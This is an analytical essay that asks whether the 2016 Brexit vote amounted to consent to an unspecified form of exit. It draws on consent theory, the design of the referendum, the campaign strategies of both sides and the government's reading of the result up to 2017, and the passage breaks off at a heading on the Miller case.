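# The 2016 Brexit Referendum as Consent to an Unknown Outcome

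## What it means to treat a vote as consent

The United Kingdom voted on 23 June 2016 on whether to stay in the European Union (EU), the bloc it had joined in 1973. Parliament had set the wording of the question in the *European Union Referendum Act 2015*. Voters were asked whether the country should "remain a member of the European Union or leave the European Union", and the ballot paper offered only those two answers. Leave won 17,410,742 votes (51.9%) and Remain 16,141,241 (48.1%), on a turnout of 72.2%, according to European Sources Online's *The EU Referendum, 23 June 2016* (2016).

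A majority voted to leave the EU, but the ballot paper did not specify what would replace membership. Any country that leaves still has some relationship with the EU, even if the two only trade under the rules that apply to everyone, and in June 2016 nobody had settled what Britain's would be. Politicians nonetheless spent the next few years presenting different versions of exit as what the people had agreed to. Judging those claims requires knowing what leaving could have meant and what conditions a vote must meet to count as agreement.

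### What leaving could have meant

The EU had 28 member states in 2016. Its economic core is the single market, in which members remove tariffs, follow common rules for goods and services, and let each other's citizens live and work where they like (free movement of people). The members also form a customs union, charging no duties on each other's goods and the same duties on goods from outside. This removes customs checks between them and means they negotiate trade deals as a group. A state leaves under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. Once its government gives notice, it has two years to negotiate. Its membership then ends, with or without an agreement, unless every other member allows more time. No state had used Article 50 when the British voted.

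The 2015 Act obliged ministers to publish examples of countries that deal with the EU from outside, and in March 2016 they did so, in the UK Government's *Alternatives to membership* (2016). Ministers wanted a Remain vote, so their verdict that no existing model came close to membership deserves some caution. Their account of how Norway or Canada dealt with the EU is easier to check. The main candidates for an end state, the lasting arrangement after exit, were these:

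| Possible end state | Single market | Customs union | Free movement of people | Payments to the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | In, except for farming and fishing | Out | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Partial access, through separate treaties | Out | Yes | Yes |
| Turkey | Out | In, for industrial goods | No | No |
| Canada | Out, with a free trade agreement | Out | No | No |
| No deal | Out, with trade on World Trade Organization rules | Out | No | No |

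Commentators came to use "soft Brexit" for an exit that kept the UK in the single market, the customs union or both. A "hard Brexit" meant leaving both, usually for a trade agreement like Canada's. "No deal" meant leaving without even an agreement on the terms of withdrawal.

These arrangements differ widely. A study for the Norwegian government found that Norway had adopted about three-quarters of EU laws, though it had no vote on any of them. EU migrants also made up a larger share of Norway's population than of Britain's. Leaving with no deal would have ended free movement, payments and EU rules together, but it would also have caused what the UK Government called "a major economic shock". In *If the UK votes to leave* (2016), Jean-Claude Piris, a former head of the legal service of the Council of the EU, counted seven alternatives to membership. He warned five months before the referendum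 that people might vote without a clear idea of any of them.

### When a yes counts as consent

A person who consents permits something that would otherwise wrong them, or takes on an obligation. Driving away in someone else's car, for example, is theft unless the owner has agreed to lend it. The philosopher A. John Simmons, probably the best-known modern critic of the idea that states rest on consent, defines it as giving another person "a special right" to act where normally only the consenter may. The study notes *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quote this definition from a 1976 paper.

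Plenty of apparent agreement does not count as consent. Philosophers usually require four conditions. The person must be competent to decide (capacity), have a tolerable way of refusing (voluntariness), and know enough about what they are agreeing to (adequate information). The agreement must also have a scope, meaning a range of outcomes it covers, that both sides could identify. In *Ballots as Signatures*, a conference paper on voting and consent, Alan Ward reports a similar list by the philosopher Keith Hyams, which adds that people cannot consent to things they have no authority to agree to.

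Capacity and voluntariness caused little trouble in 2016. The voters were adults and nobody made them vote. The doubts concern information and scope.

How much a person needs to know to give consent is debatable. *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011), a post on the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, borrows a fairly modest standard from medical ethics, that people should know their options and at least something about what each involves. The ballot paper gave Leave voters no way to choose among the options, so even a voter who knew them from reading the government's paper, and so might seem to have met this standard, did not know which one would follow.

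The scope need not be exact either. Ward imagines someone who promises, on the way into a bar, to have a friend's back. Neither has spelled out what that means, but it is still a real promise. It may commit the speaker to praising the friend in front of a stranger, but not to joining a fight that the friend picks, if the friend knows the speaker would never have agreed to that. Their shared understanding both supplies the promise's content and limits it. Ward adds that two people who know they interpret the words differently need something more explicit. The seventeen million Leave voters reached the same answer for many different reasons, so they seem much less likely than two friends to have had a shared understanding of what they were agreeing to.

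### Consent and mandate

Hyams's condition about authority matters more in a referendum than in a private bargain. People can lend out only their own cars, but leaving the EU changed the legal position of more people than those who voted for it. These included the 16 million who voted Remain, nearly 13 million registered voters who did not vote, and people from elsewhere in the EU who lived in Britain. Most of this last group had no vote, since the *European Union Referendum Act 2015* broadly followed the rules for parliamentary elections. Leave voters, about 37% of the electorate, could not waive any of these people's claims, however well informed their own consent was.

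A majority vote can give politicians a mandate, which is the authority to carry out a policy. A mandate may be weaker than the consent of each voter, and it is certainly easier to obtain, since it requires a fair procedure and more votes on one side than on the other. The losers need not have agreed to the policy and may go on opposing it. Common ways of describing a vote blur this difference between a mandate and consent. Bleeding Heart Libertarians points out that saying "the people chose" a policy overlooks those who chose a competing one.

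Politicians could therefore have had a mandate to take Britain out of the EU without having anything like the consent of the British. This refutes some of the grander claims about 2016, but it leaves open what the mandate covered, because a mandate has to be for something. The day after the vote, James Strong, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, wrote that some people had voted Leave to reduce immigration and others to recover powers from Brussels while keeping the best possible trade with Europe. The other EU governments treated free movement as a condition of access to the single market, so an exit that satisfied one group would probably disappoint the other, and no one could tell from the count how large either group was.

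### Does voting express consent at all?

The discussion so far depends on the assumption that casting a vote can express consent. Philosophers have long disputed this, mostly in debates about political obligation, the supposed moral duty to obey the laws of one's own state.

John Locke held in 1690 that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed. Since hardly anyone expressly agrees to a government, he relied on tacit consent, which he thought people gave merely by being within a country's territory. David Hume replied in 1752 that this was like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces most later doubts about consent theory to Hume and Simmons.

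Simmons accepts that silence can be binding consent. In an example that T. R. Edward retells, the chair of a company board announces that the next meeting will move to Tuesday at eight, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented because they had a reasonable time to object and could do so easily. Ward quotes another of Simmons's requirements, that dissenting must not harm the dissenter too much. For most people, living in the country where they were born does not meet that requirement.

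Voting looks more promising, since people at least do it deliberately. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, even reads Locke as locating express consent chiefly in seeking to vote. John Plamenatz, a political theorist writing in the 1960s, thought that voting almost automatically amounted to consent. Suppose someone votes for Smith, whom they dislike, purely to keep Brown out. If Smith wins, Plamenatz argued, it would be odd to say that this voter did not consent to Smith's holding the office.

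In *Democracy and disobedience* (1973), Peter Singer made the more careful claim that voters give "quasi-consent" rather than actual consent. By freely taking part in a fair vote, they lead everyone else to believe that they will abide by the result, and so they come under the same obligation as if they had consented. In 2016 this would apply to both sides. A Remain voter who meant to respect the result only if Remain won was asking Leave voters to accept a risk that the Remain voter would not share.

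Critics reply that people vote for too many reasons for a vote to have such a fixed meaning. Morris (1995) explains in *Review of A. John Simmons, On the Edge of Anarchy* that Simmons requires consent to be intentional and informed as well as voluntary, and a person may vote to limit the damage without meaning to give anybody a right to anything. Carole Pateman, a political theorist who also compares consent to promising, insists that citizens must be able to find out what kind of commitment they are making and whether they have good reasons to make it. Ward quotes this passage but softens it, arguing that nobody can work out every detail beforehand. Even the softened requirement is hard to meet in a vote whose possible outcomes ranged from a relationship like Norway's to no deal.

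Ramelet (2020), in *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, uses a looser notion of consent, a citizen's inward acceptance of the power that others hold over them, and still concludes that votes are poor evidence of it. A voter may accept the winners, the procedure, or membership of the political community without accepting the others, and the only way to learn which is to ask. Ramelet is writing about elections, where the winners have usually published a manifesto. The Leave answer had no manifesto, so a vote for it is even weaker evidence of consent.

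Another objection is that a person's vote does not determine what they get. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Democracy Does Not Rest on the Consent of the Governed* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), contrasts voting with buying a guitar amplifier. Brennan received the amplifier only because he ordered it, and he could have chosen not to. In the referendum, Leave won by 1,269,501 votes, so no single voter's choice altered the result. People who voted Remain or did not vote left the EU along with everyone else.

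Ward says that people who vote in a non-binding referendum are "not consenting to anything". The 2016 referendum was legally non-binding, because the Act ordered a vote but attached no consequence to the result. But concluding that its voters consented to nothing seems too hasty, even on Ward's own account. He argues that a vote can amount to consent where the people taking part commonly understand it that way. In 2016 the government had told every household that it would carry out the decision, and hardly anyone thought they were answering an opinion poll.

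Singer's argument, which survives these objections better than Plamenatz's, gives the losing side a reason to accept that Britain would leave. It does very little to establish which form of exit the winning side had accepted. Politicians who spoke of what "the people" had agreed to tended to conflate a Remain voter's duty to respect the result with a Leave voter's consent to a particular form of exit.

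### Unspecified, uncertain and unforeseeable

Ignorance of the outcome does not always spoil consent. A good deal depends on why the person was ignorant.

An outcome is unspecified if somebody could have settled it beforehand but did not. Britain's future trade model was unspecified. Ministers could have announced which arrangement they would seek after a Leave vote, and the Leave campaign could have committed itself to one. Dhingra and Sampson (2016), in *Life after Brexit*, pointed out before the referendum that neither had put forward concrete proposals. The Centre for European Reform (2016), a think tank, later told a parliamentary committee that this had prevented civil servants from making useful contingency plans. However, Britain could have specified only what it would ask for. The Norway model, for example, needed the agreement of the 27 remaining members and of Norway, Iceland and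 Liechtenstein. A more detailed question would have told voters what their government would seek, but not whether the other countries would agree to it.

People knew that leaving would alter trade and investment, but no one could know by how much, which is why economists still argue over how their forecasts compare with what followed. Voters can consent despite this kind of uncertainty, just as people who buy shares consent to the risk of a loss as long as they understand that they are taking one. A voter who had heard the forecasts and decided that self-government was worth the risk is in much the same position, unlike a voter who believed there was no risk.

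An unforeseeable outcome is one that nobody could have listed in advance. Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 and was in lockdown against Covid-19 less than two months later. Governments had planned for a pandemic of some kind for years, but nobody in 2016 could have foreseen that this one would arrive around the time of exit, closing borders and shrinking the economy for reasons unrelated to the referendum. If Leave voters consented to that at all, they did so only in the sense that anyone making a decision about the future accepts that unexpected things will happen.

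The phrase "no one could foresee" therefore fits the pandemic, but not the choice between a soft and a hard Brexit, which people in Britain had described in print and then left unmade. Nor does it fit the problem of the Irish border, which later dominated the negotiations. Three months before the vote, the UK Government had warned that under most of the alternatives to EU membership, goods crossing between Northern Ireland and the Republic would face customs controls. Many voters no doubt never heard the warning, and they may have a fair complaint about how the two campaigns informed them, but they cannot blame the border problem on bad luck, as they can the pandemic.

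## 2002 to June 2016: how the question came before the terms

Years before the referendum, some of the politicians who later pushed hardest for Britain to leave the EU had argued that voters should see the terms of a constitutional change before approving it. Parliament still put the question to voters without setting out the terms of leaving, and by the campaign both sides had reasons to leave them unspecified.

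### Two early warnings

On 26 November 2002 the House of Commons debated a Labour plan to let the English regions vote on having elected assemblies. David Davis, who in July 2016 became the first minister for leaving the EU, led the Conservative opposition to it. He complained that the government had the order wrong: "vote first, proposition afterwards" (Hansard, *Regional Assemblies (Preparations) Bill*). Politicians should not ask people to vote on "a blank sheet of paper", he said, and expect them to trust that someone would fill in the details. He wanted MPs to debate the detailed legislation first and voters to judge it afterwards.

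The government could answer David Davis better than ministers could have in 2016, because John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, had already published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) on the assemblies and promised voters a further summary of the assemblies' powers before any referendum. Davis also proposed that at least half the electorate should have to turn out and a majority of those voting should have to back change, so that any winning side would have the support of at least a quarter of the electorate. He would have set a slightly higher threshold for a change as large as the Scottish Parliament. Leave won the votes of about 37% of the electorate in 2016, so his speech counts against the form of the question but not the size of the result.

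Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative backbencher and later a prominent supporter of a hard Brexit, came closer to the eventual problem in October 2011, when MPs debated a motion calling for a referendum on the EU. The motion, which the New Statesman (2011) printed, would have let voters choose to stay on the current terms, to leave, or to renegotiate and create "a new relationship based on trade and co-operation". Martin Horwood, a Liberal Democrat, asked how the votes would be counted. With three options, one can come first with far less than half the vote, and a different method of counting can produce a different winner. Rees-Mogg replied that later legislation could settle this. According to Hansard's *National Referendum on the European Union* (2011), he added that "we could have two referendums", and that it might make more sense to hold the second after the renegotiation had finished.

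Rees-Mogg was thinking of new terms of membership, not terms of exit, so the remark does not commit him to a confirmatory vote on Brexit. But the same reasoning applies to exit terms, since people can judge a deal only after it has been negotiated. MPs rejected the motion by 483 votes to 111, according to UK Parliament's *Backbench business debate on the holding of an EU referendum* (2011).

### Why the Leave side chose to have no plan

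David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, promised in 2013 to renegotiate Britain's EU membership and then hold a vote on staying or leaving. He won a parliamentary majority in May 2015. A month later Dominic Cummings, who was organising the group that became Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, asked on his blog whether his side needed a plan for what would follow a win.

Cummings wrote that a government that wanted to leave would obviously need a plan, but a campaign has no power to negotiate anything. He also did not think that opponents of the EU could agree on a plan, because they had been divided for years about basic questions. One detailed proposal, called Flexcit, would have kept Britain in the single market for a transitional period, with a modified form of free movement, while ministers worked on something better. Cummings found it interesting, but many people who wanted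 to leave wanted above all to end free movement.

Even if they had agreed, Cummings thought, leaving would raise endless questions of detail that even a plan of 20,000 pages could not answer. A longer plan would also contain more mistakes for opponents to find. Its writers would have to guess what voters might accept, which would make it harder still to rally people behind it. Hardly anyone would follow the argument. In his own market research, fewer than one person in a hundred had heard of the European Economic Area, the arrangement through which Norway takes part in the single market. He concluded that a plan might give the other side something to attack that his own side could not defend, and that there was much to gain by avoiding the subject.

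That left what he considered the campaign's biggest problem, the fear that leaving was a leap in the dark. He estimated that about a third of voters wanted to leave and another third disliked the EU but worried about getting out. To win over the worried third, he suggested telling them that they would get another vote. Britain would still be a member on the day after the referendum, whatever the result, and a new government team would have to negotiate a deal and then put it to the public. Someone who voted to stay might wait decades for another chance. By this argument, voting to leave was the cautious choice, because only that vote kept both options open.

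Cummings had a democratic argument for the second vote as well as a tactical one. The exit negotiations would settle far more than an ordinary election does, so he thought the public should have a say on the result. His scheme would have largely solved the problem of scope, because after the first vote authorised ministers to negotiate an exit, the public would have voted on the particular exit they negotiated.

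Cummings then asked the polling company ICM to test the idea. He reported in *ICM poll shows public support for a second referendum on the EU* (2015) that the public favoured a second referendum and that the prospect of one made a vote to leave "less scary", which might help his side win. He added that most people had not yet thought about the first vote, so their views on a second were bound to be hazy. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, reportedly liked the plan.

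Vote Leave did not adopt the idea of a second referendum. Cummings wrote that summer that he had not made up his mind and that the decision was not his, so the reasons must partly be inferred. One is that the campaign could not deliver a second referendum any more than a trade deal. Cummings had expected public opinion to force the parties into offering one, but Cameron dismissed the possibility, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The UK's 'new settlement' in the EU* noted in February 2016. A promise that the prime minister had already ruled out would have reassured few people.

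Committed opponents of the EU also had grounds to fear a second vote. European governments had several times held a second referendum after losing the first, and Cummings himself had pointed out that ministers might use one to reverse a defeat. According to the political scientist Richard Rose in *How binding can an EU referendum be?*, the Conservative MPs Philip Davies and David Nuttall proposed a law requiring the government to give notice of withdrawal within 28 days of a Leave vote and forbidding another referendum until Britain was out. Nuttall had also proposed the three-option motion of 2011.

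In Cummings's draft script, the long wait for another vote was a reason to fear voting to stay, and the promise of another vote was the reason not to fear voting to leave. Vote Leave dropped the promise but kept the warning, saying in a campaign presentation that "we might not get another vote on this for forty years or more".

### What Parliament enacted

When ministers introduced the referendum bill in May 2015, they said it would give people "a very simple choice" (UK government, *Government publishes EU Referendum Bill*, 2015). Their draft question asked only whether the UK should remain a member of the EU. In September the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees British votes, advised Parliament to name both options and drop the Yes and No boxes (Law Society of Scotland, *EU referendum should not be "Yes/No" question*, 2015). Parliament accepted the advice. The new wording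 was fairer, but it also made the two answers look more alike than they were, since remaining meant keeping an existing relationship and leaving could mean any other.

In the 2015 Act Parliament set the question, the answers and the franchise, and gave ministers until the end of 2017 to hold the vote. It required them to publish two reports at least ten weeks beforehand, one on what Cameron had obtained in his renegotiation and the other on the rights and obligations of membership, with examples of non-member countries. Ministers could choose how many countries to describe and which ones, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *European Union Referendum Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015). They did not have to say which example they would follow after a vote to leave.

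Parliament set no threshold and did not require the government to start the exit process, publish its negotiating aims or bring a deal back to the voters. Rose (2015), in *Three key issues have been neglected in the EU Referendum Bill*, pointed out several of these gaps while the House of Lords could still fill them. He asked whether a low turnout would count, how any renegotiation would work and how far the vote would bind the government.

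In 2011 Britain voted on whether to elect MPs by the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates. Parliament had already passed the new system into law and told ministers to bring it into force if Yes won. The drafters of the 2015 Act copied many of the campaign rules in its schedules from the 2011 statute. They could not copy the provision for carrying out the result, because there was no new arrangement to bring into force.

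### Votes with a proposal attached

In 1998 voters in Northern Ireland decided whether to accept the Good Friday Agreement, the settlement meant to end three decades of political violence. The parties had finished negotiating it six weeks before the vote. The government delivered the text to households, and the question on the ballot paper identified the document by its official number. People who voted Yes were therefore approving a specific text, although some of its passages were ambiguous, notably on when paramilitary groups would give up their weapons, and nobody could promise that it would work.

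Scotland's independence referendum of 2014 falls somewhere in between. The Scottish government published a white paper of more than 600 pages on how an independent Scotland would run its affairs, and the two campaigns argued over it for months. Voters did not formally approve the plan, because the ballot asked only whether Scotland should be an independent country. The plan also depended on other people's agreement. For instance, the Scottish government planned to keep sharing the pound, but the main parties at Westminster refused. The white paper gave voters a good idea of what their government would ask for, but it also gave opponents the kind of target that Cummings wanted to avoid.

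The constitutional lawyer Leah Trueblood uses both cases in *The Merits and Meaning of a 'Second' Referendum* (2018) to argue that a proposal should normally come before the vote. Drafting one obliges politicians to consult, compromise and consider minorities, which gives the losers some reason to accept the outcome. Voters can then compare real options, and representatives know afterwards what the public has told them to do. Trueblood argues that a vote without a proposal is too blunt to show what people want, because they reach the same answer for such different reasons, but is much better at showing what they reject. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey for this reason saw the referendum as a people's veto.

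This fits 2016 quite well, and Brexit was not the only British case of a vote coming before the proposal. Trueblood points out that under the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, a majority for a united Ireland would oblige ministers to lay proposals before Parliament after the vote, once the British and Irish governments had agreed on them.

Jacob Eisler, a legal scholar, traces the trouble to a mismatch between the two answers. In *Dissonant Referendum Design and Turmoil in Representation* he applies a non-binding code of good practice from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. The code distinguishes a concrete proposal, which tells a government what to do, from a question of principle, which leaves the details to politicians, and it advises against mixing the two in one referendum. In Eisler's view, Remain was a concrete proposal and Leave was a question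 of principle. The Electoral Commission did not raise the mismatch because it considered only whether voters would understand the wording.

Eisler is mainly interested in how the mismatch affects politicians afterwards. Normally they compete for the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are ranked by their views. After Leave won, they still had to choose a policy, but the one nearly half the voters liked best was no longer available. They could ignore Remain voters and aim for the median Leave voter, or they could count everyone's preferences among the available forms of exit.

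In 2016 these two courses could have led to very different exits. Suppose all the voters were lined up from the softest preferred exit to the hardest, and Remain voters, unable to have membership, settled for the softest. They would fill the first 48.1% of the line. The median voter would be only 1.9 percentage points into the Leave side and would want a softer exit than about 96% of Leave voters. A government that counted everyone would have chosen something like the Norway model and disappointed most Leave voters. One that aimed for the middle of the Leave side might have chosen something that most of the country liked less than staying in. Real opinion did not fit neatly on one line, since a voter could care about immigration and trade separately, but neither course follows from the ballot paper.

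### What the campaigns said would follow

Voters had the campaigns to go on as well as the ballot paper. If the campaigns had made the outcome of leaving clear enough, a vote for Leave might have included consent to that outcome by common understanding, much as a friend's promise can include things that neither friend spelled out.

The leading campaigners were fairly clear about the single market. In a speech on 19 April 2016, Michael Gove, the justice secretary and one of the leaders of Vote Leave, said that Britain would belong to a free trade zone stretching "from Iceland to Turkey" and would trade with the single market without obeying EU law or accepting free movement. In the BBC's *Michael Gove sets out post-exit UK-EU trade vision* (2016), Laura Kuenssberg, the broadcaster's political editor, judged that he had supplied some of the missing answers but not all. When an interviewer asked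 Gove on 8 May whether Britain should stay inside the single market, he said no. George Osborne, the chancellor, called leaving it "catastrophic" for jobs and incomes, according to the BBC's *EU referendum* (2016), and the Remain campaign described Gove's answer as a "huge moment". Cameron also told viewers a fortnight before the vote that leaving the EU meant leaving the single market.

Other Leave supporters had said different things. The fact-checking charity Full Fact collected several of their remarks in *What was promised about the customs union before the referendum?* (2018). Daniel Hannan, a Conservative member of the European Parliament, said in 2015 that "absolutely nobody" was threatening Britain's place in the single market. Arron Banks, a co-founder of the rival campaign Leave.EU, wrote later that year that the Norway option increasingly looked the best. *Claim that Brexit was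 not a vote to leave single market* (2017), published by The Ferret, notes that Nigel Farage, the leader of the UK Independence Party, had also spoken well of that option. Full Fact treats such remarks as exceptions, and most of its examples date from before the official campaign.

Leave supporters disagreed even about whether Gove's answer mattered. Roland Smith, who wanted Britain to leave under the Norway model, called it "ultimately irrelevant" in a statement from the Adam Smith Institute (2016), a free-market think tank. He expected a House of Commons full of Remain supporters to take charge after the vote and choose something softer. A former member of Vote Leave's staff wrote in the New Statesman (2017) that Remain had no basis for telling voters they would lose the single market, and called the claim perhaps its "most deceptive lie". That charge is hard to accept, since Gove had said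 much the same on television. But if one of the campaign's own staff did not think his words settled the matter, voters could hardly have been sure that they did.

Leave campaigners often promised "access" to the single market while rejecting membership of it. Almost any country has some access if its firms pay the tariffs and meet the rules, but a voter could hear the word as a promise that little would change. Gove's phrase "free trade zone" was similarly vague. In the Centre for European Reform's *A free trade zone stretching from Iceland to Turkey* (2026), the economist John Springford called it "veiled language" and said the whole strategy had been to avoid specifics. Cummings's post of June 2015 supports that account.

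Full Fact found that campaigners hardly mentioned the customs union. They often promised that Britain would make its own trade deals, but left listeners to work out that this would be difficult inside a customs union.

Many people will have relied on the official voting guide. The Electoral Commission (2016) gave each campaign a page to fill as it liked, and neither campaign used the words "single market". Vote Leave wrote that Britain would "trade with Europe" without giving permanent control to people whom voters could not remove. Full Fact examined this claim in its *EU Referendum Voting Guide* and explained that Britain might either stay in the single market or leave it and seek a trade deal.

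An attentive Leave voter therefore had good reason to expect Britain to leave the single market. That narrowed the likely outcomes, and it weakens the later complaint that nobody had mentioned the possibility. But the result could still be anything from a close trade agreement to no deal, and the people who said Britain would leave the single market could not commit the next government to doing so.

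Vote Leave turned down a detailed plan on the grounds that it was not a government, but it sometimes made promises about procedure that only a government could keep. It published a timetable with six bills for Parliament to pass and a trade deal with the EU by 2020, according to The Independent's *EU referendum* (2016). In its own presentation, it assured people that talks on a new deal would come before the legal steps for leaving. Gove similarly said that Britain could "set the pace", in ConservativeHome's *Gove's EU speech key extracts* (2016). Anyone who believed this would have expected to know the terms before Britain was committed to leaving. The government instead gave formal notice in March 2017, before the negotiations had begun.

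### Remain's open future

Leave campaigners replied that Remain voters did not know what they were choosing either. Vote Leave said "There is no status quo on offer", pointing to plans for closer union among eurozone countries and to the states waiting to join the EU. Gove compared a vote to stay with being a hostage "locked in the boot of a car". Hannan (2016), in *Here's what happens when Britain votes to leave*, argued that staying was the radical break, because Britain would be accepting further integration, while leaving would be a gradual change of direction. The Conservative MP John Redwood, in *What will life be like out of the EU?*, wanted journalists to start asking the Remain side what the future inside the EU looked like.

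Cameron's renegotiated terms were less settled than he suggested. His agreement would take effect only if Britain voted to stay. In *Renegotiation of the UK relationship with the EU*, the law firm Slaughter and May advised that the agreement was binding under international law, contrary to Vote Leave's claims. But it also advised that parts of the agreement needed later treaty changes or new EU legislation, and that some measures might face challenges in the EU's courts.

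But the two options were uncertain in different ways. Remain voters knew what arrangement they would have the morning after the vote, but not how it would later change. Leave voters faced the same uncertainty about later changes, and nobody had specified what their arrangement would be in the first place. British governments could also veto changes to the EU treaties, and the *European Union Act 2011* required them to hold a referendum before agreeing to one that transferred significant powers to Brussels. If Britain stayed, voters would therefore have a further say on the kind of change that Leave campaigners warned about most. They had no such guarantee about the terms of exit. Eisler's description of Remain as a concrete proposal is a little generous, because its future was partly open, but Remain was still more clearly defined than Leave.

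### A promise to act and no plan for acting

In April 2016 the government sent every household a leaflet in which it argued for Remain and promised to implement whatever the voters decided. Ministers had used similar language since the bill became law, when the UK government (2015) announced that the British people would have "the final and decisive say". In law the vote was only advisory, and Eisler quotes the Supreme Court's later observation that some ministers had called the referendum advisory and others decisive.

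The leaflet was less direct about the single market than Cameron or Gove. It contrasted the "full access" that Britain had as a member with the uncertainty of leaving but, as Full Fact's *The Conservative manifesto on the single market* (2017) points out, did not say outright that leaving the EU meant leaving the market. It did warn that no other country had obtained significant access without following EU rules, paying into the budget and accepting EU citizens. That was a fair description of the trade-off, and Full Fact's *The government's EU leaflet* (2016) broadly confirmed it for Norway. Readers could learn from the leaflet that more control over immigration would probably mean less access to the market, but not which of the two the government would give up.

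Ministers could have given voters a worked-out plan for leaving, but chose not to for political reasons. A plan would have made leaving look more manageable, and Cameron's side was calling it a leap in the dark. Eisler finds it ironic that the government that set the question also tried to exploit the vagueness of the Leave option. Vote Leave needed the same vagueness to hold together people who wanted incompatible things, so neither side had much interest in spelling out what leaving would mean.

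The refusal went beyond what ministers told the public. They had promised every household that they would carry out an instruction to leave, but the government decided not to instruct key departments, including the Foreign Office, to plan for a Leave vote. The Treasury and the Bank of England prepared for trouble in the financial markets, but officials had no plan for leaving when the vote came. In July 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called the decision not to plan gross negligence.

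## June 2016 to 2017: the result read as the will of the people

David Cameron announced his resignation the morning after the vote. His government had declined to plan for leaving, yet Cameron (2016), in *EU referendum outcome*, called the will of the British people "an instruction that must be delivered". He in effect left his successor to decide what the instruction was, as well as when to start the Article 50 process.

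The winners did not explain the result either. Wright (2016), in *Taking Back Control?*, compared the first speeches leading politicians gave on 24 June. Boris Johnson used the word "people" 14 times in under two minutes and said there was no need for haste. Michael Gove talked about openness but never mentioned "control", the central word in Vote Leave's slogan. Nigel Farage announced a victory for "real people", "ordinary people" and "decent people", which, as Wright observes, implied that Remain voters were none of these. That evening Daniel Hannan said on the BBC that leaving would not radically reduce immigration.

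### From "Brexit means Brexit" to leaving the single market

Theresa May, the home secretary, had quietly backed Remain. When she entered the contest on 30 June to succeed Cameron, she had to convince Conservatives that she would take Britain out of the EU, and she used the phrase "Brexit means Brexit" to do so. In *Theresa May's launch statement*, May (2016) then ruled out attempts to stay in the EU, attempts to rejoin it "through the back door", and a second referendum. Her slogan therefore had a fairly definite meaning at first, but it did not specify the kind of exit.

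Later in the speech, May said there was "clearly no mandate" for a deal that accepted free movement as it had worked until then. This was true, since the ballot paper did not mention free movement, but for the same reason there was no mandate to end it. May treated the lack of a mandate for one policy as a mandate for the opposite one, and people who want quite different things can argue this way. Years later a British minister, in the *Speech on the UK's future relationship with the European Union*, said that "no one voted for" the trade barriers that had followed exit.

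Leave campaigners had talked about immigration constantly, so May could reasonably judge that many of their voters would reject a deal that left it unchanged. But this was a political judgement about part of the winning side, and Hannan had made a different one six days earlier.

Theresa May became prime minister on 13 July, after her last rival, the energy minister Andrea Leadsom, withdrew before Conservative members could vote. The Conservatives had won the 2015 election on a manifesto that said "yes to the Single Market" as part of its plans for a reformed EU, so any popular authority for leaving the single market had to come from the referendum.

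She began to do so at her party's conference on 2 October. May (2016), in *Theresa May Brexit speech to Conservative conference in Birmingham*, dismissed the choice between soft and hard Brexit as a "false dichotomy", which she said was often spread by people who had not accepted the result. She ruled out a "Norway model" and a "Switzerland model". She said Britain was not leaving only to give up control of immigration again or to return to the jurisdiction of the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Members of the single market must accept free movement, so this all but ruled out membership, though she did not say so.

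May's reason was that the country had voted to leave the EU "and become a fully-independent, sovereign country". The ballot paper mentioned only leaving the EU. Many Leave voters would no doubt have agreed with the rest, but Norway is also an independent country, and its voters have twice refused to join the EU. May had promised in June that nobody would take Britain back in by the back door. Crines pointed out in *May's Hard Brexit means taking back control* that by October she was treating soft Brexit itself as a back-door attempt to remain.

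Not everyone thought May had settled much. A columnist in Prospect's *Theresa May's game of Brexit chicken* (2016) found the speech "only slightly less gnomic" than her earlier statements. But Philip Hammond, the chancellor, later recalled being "completely and utterly horrified", according to Global Government Forum's *Black comedy of errors*, because Number 10 had spent months saying that Britain could achieve its aims inside the single market. He said neither the cabinet nor the Treasury had seen the text. Hammond called it "almost a coup" and suspected that May had not grasped what she was ruling out. Her adviser Nick Timothy denied in Varsity's *Nick Timothy* that he had pressed her into these positions. The two men were openly hostile to each other, so neither is a neutral witness. But if Hammond is right about who saw the text, a handful of people in Downing Street worked out what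 the voters had meant.

On 17 January 2017, at Lancaster House in London, May made explicit that Britain would leave the single market. In her speech, *The government's negotiating objectives for exiting the EU*, she argued that staying in would mean accepting free movement, obeying EU rules without a vote on them, and leaving the European Court of Justice with direct authority in Britain. It would "to all intents and purposes mean not leaving the EU at all". The first two points describe Norway's position well. The third is weaker, because Norway answers to a separate court, though one that usually follows the EU's. These were good reasons to dislike the Norway model, but Britain would still have left the EU if it had adopted it.

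She added that both campaigns had made it clear that a vote to leave the EU was a vote to leave the single market. This was her best evidence. It was largely accurate about what the leading campaigners had said, but not about the pages the two campaigns wrote for the official voting guide.

May argued differently about the customs union, which campaigners had hardly mentioned. She did not claim that voters had decided the matter. She said that she herself wanted Britain to make its own trade agreements, and so did not want it to share the EU's common trade policy or external tariff. She did want some kind of customs agreement, and had "an open mind" about whether that meant a new treaty or associate membership. BBC News' *Brexit* interpreted this as a request for a tariff-free customs union with the EU and the freedom to sign trade deals elsewhere, a combination that full membership of the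 EU's customs union does not allow.

Ministers took months more to agree on leaving the customs union. After the October speech, Hammond told a committee of MPs that the government was still reviewing the matter, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In June 2017, Verdict reported him saying that Britain would leave the customs union and that the question now was what would replace it. That summer, he and Liam Fox, the trade secretary, wrote a joint newspaper article, summarised by PoliticsHome, promising that Britain would leave both the customs union and the single market in March 2019.

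At Lancaster House May also said that people had voted "with their eyes open", accepting that the road ahead would be uncertain at times. This comes close to claiming informed consent, but it does not distinguish what was uncertain from what was unspecified. People can accept that nobody knows how leaving will affect trade without accepting whatever trade policy a later prime minister prefers.

### The Miller case

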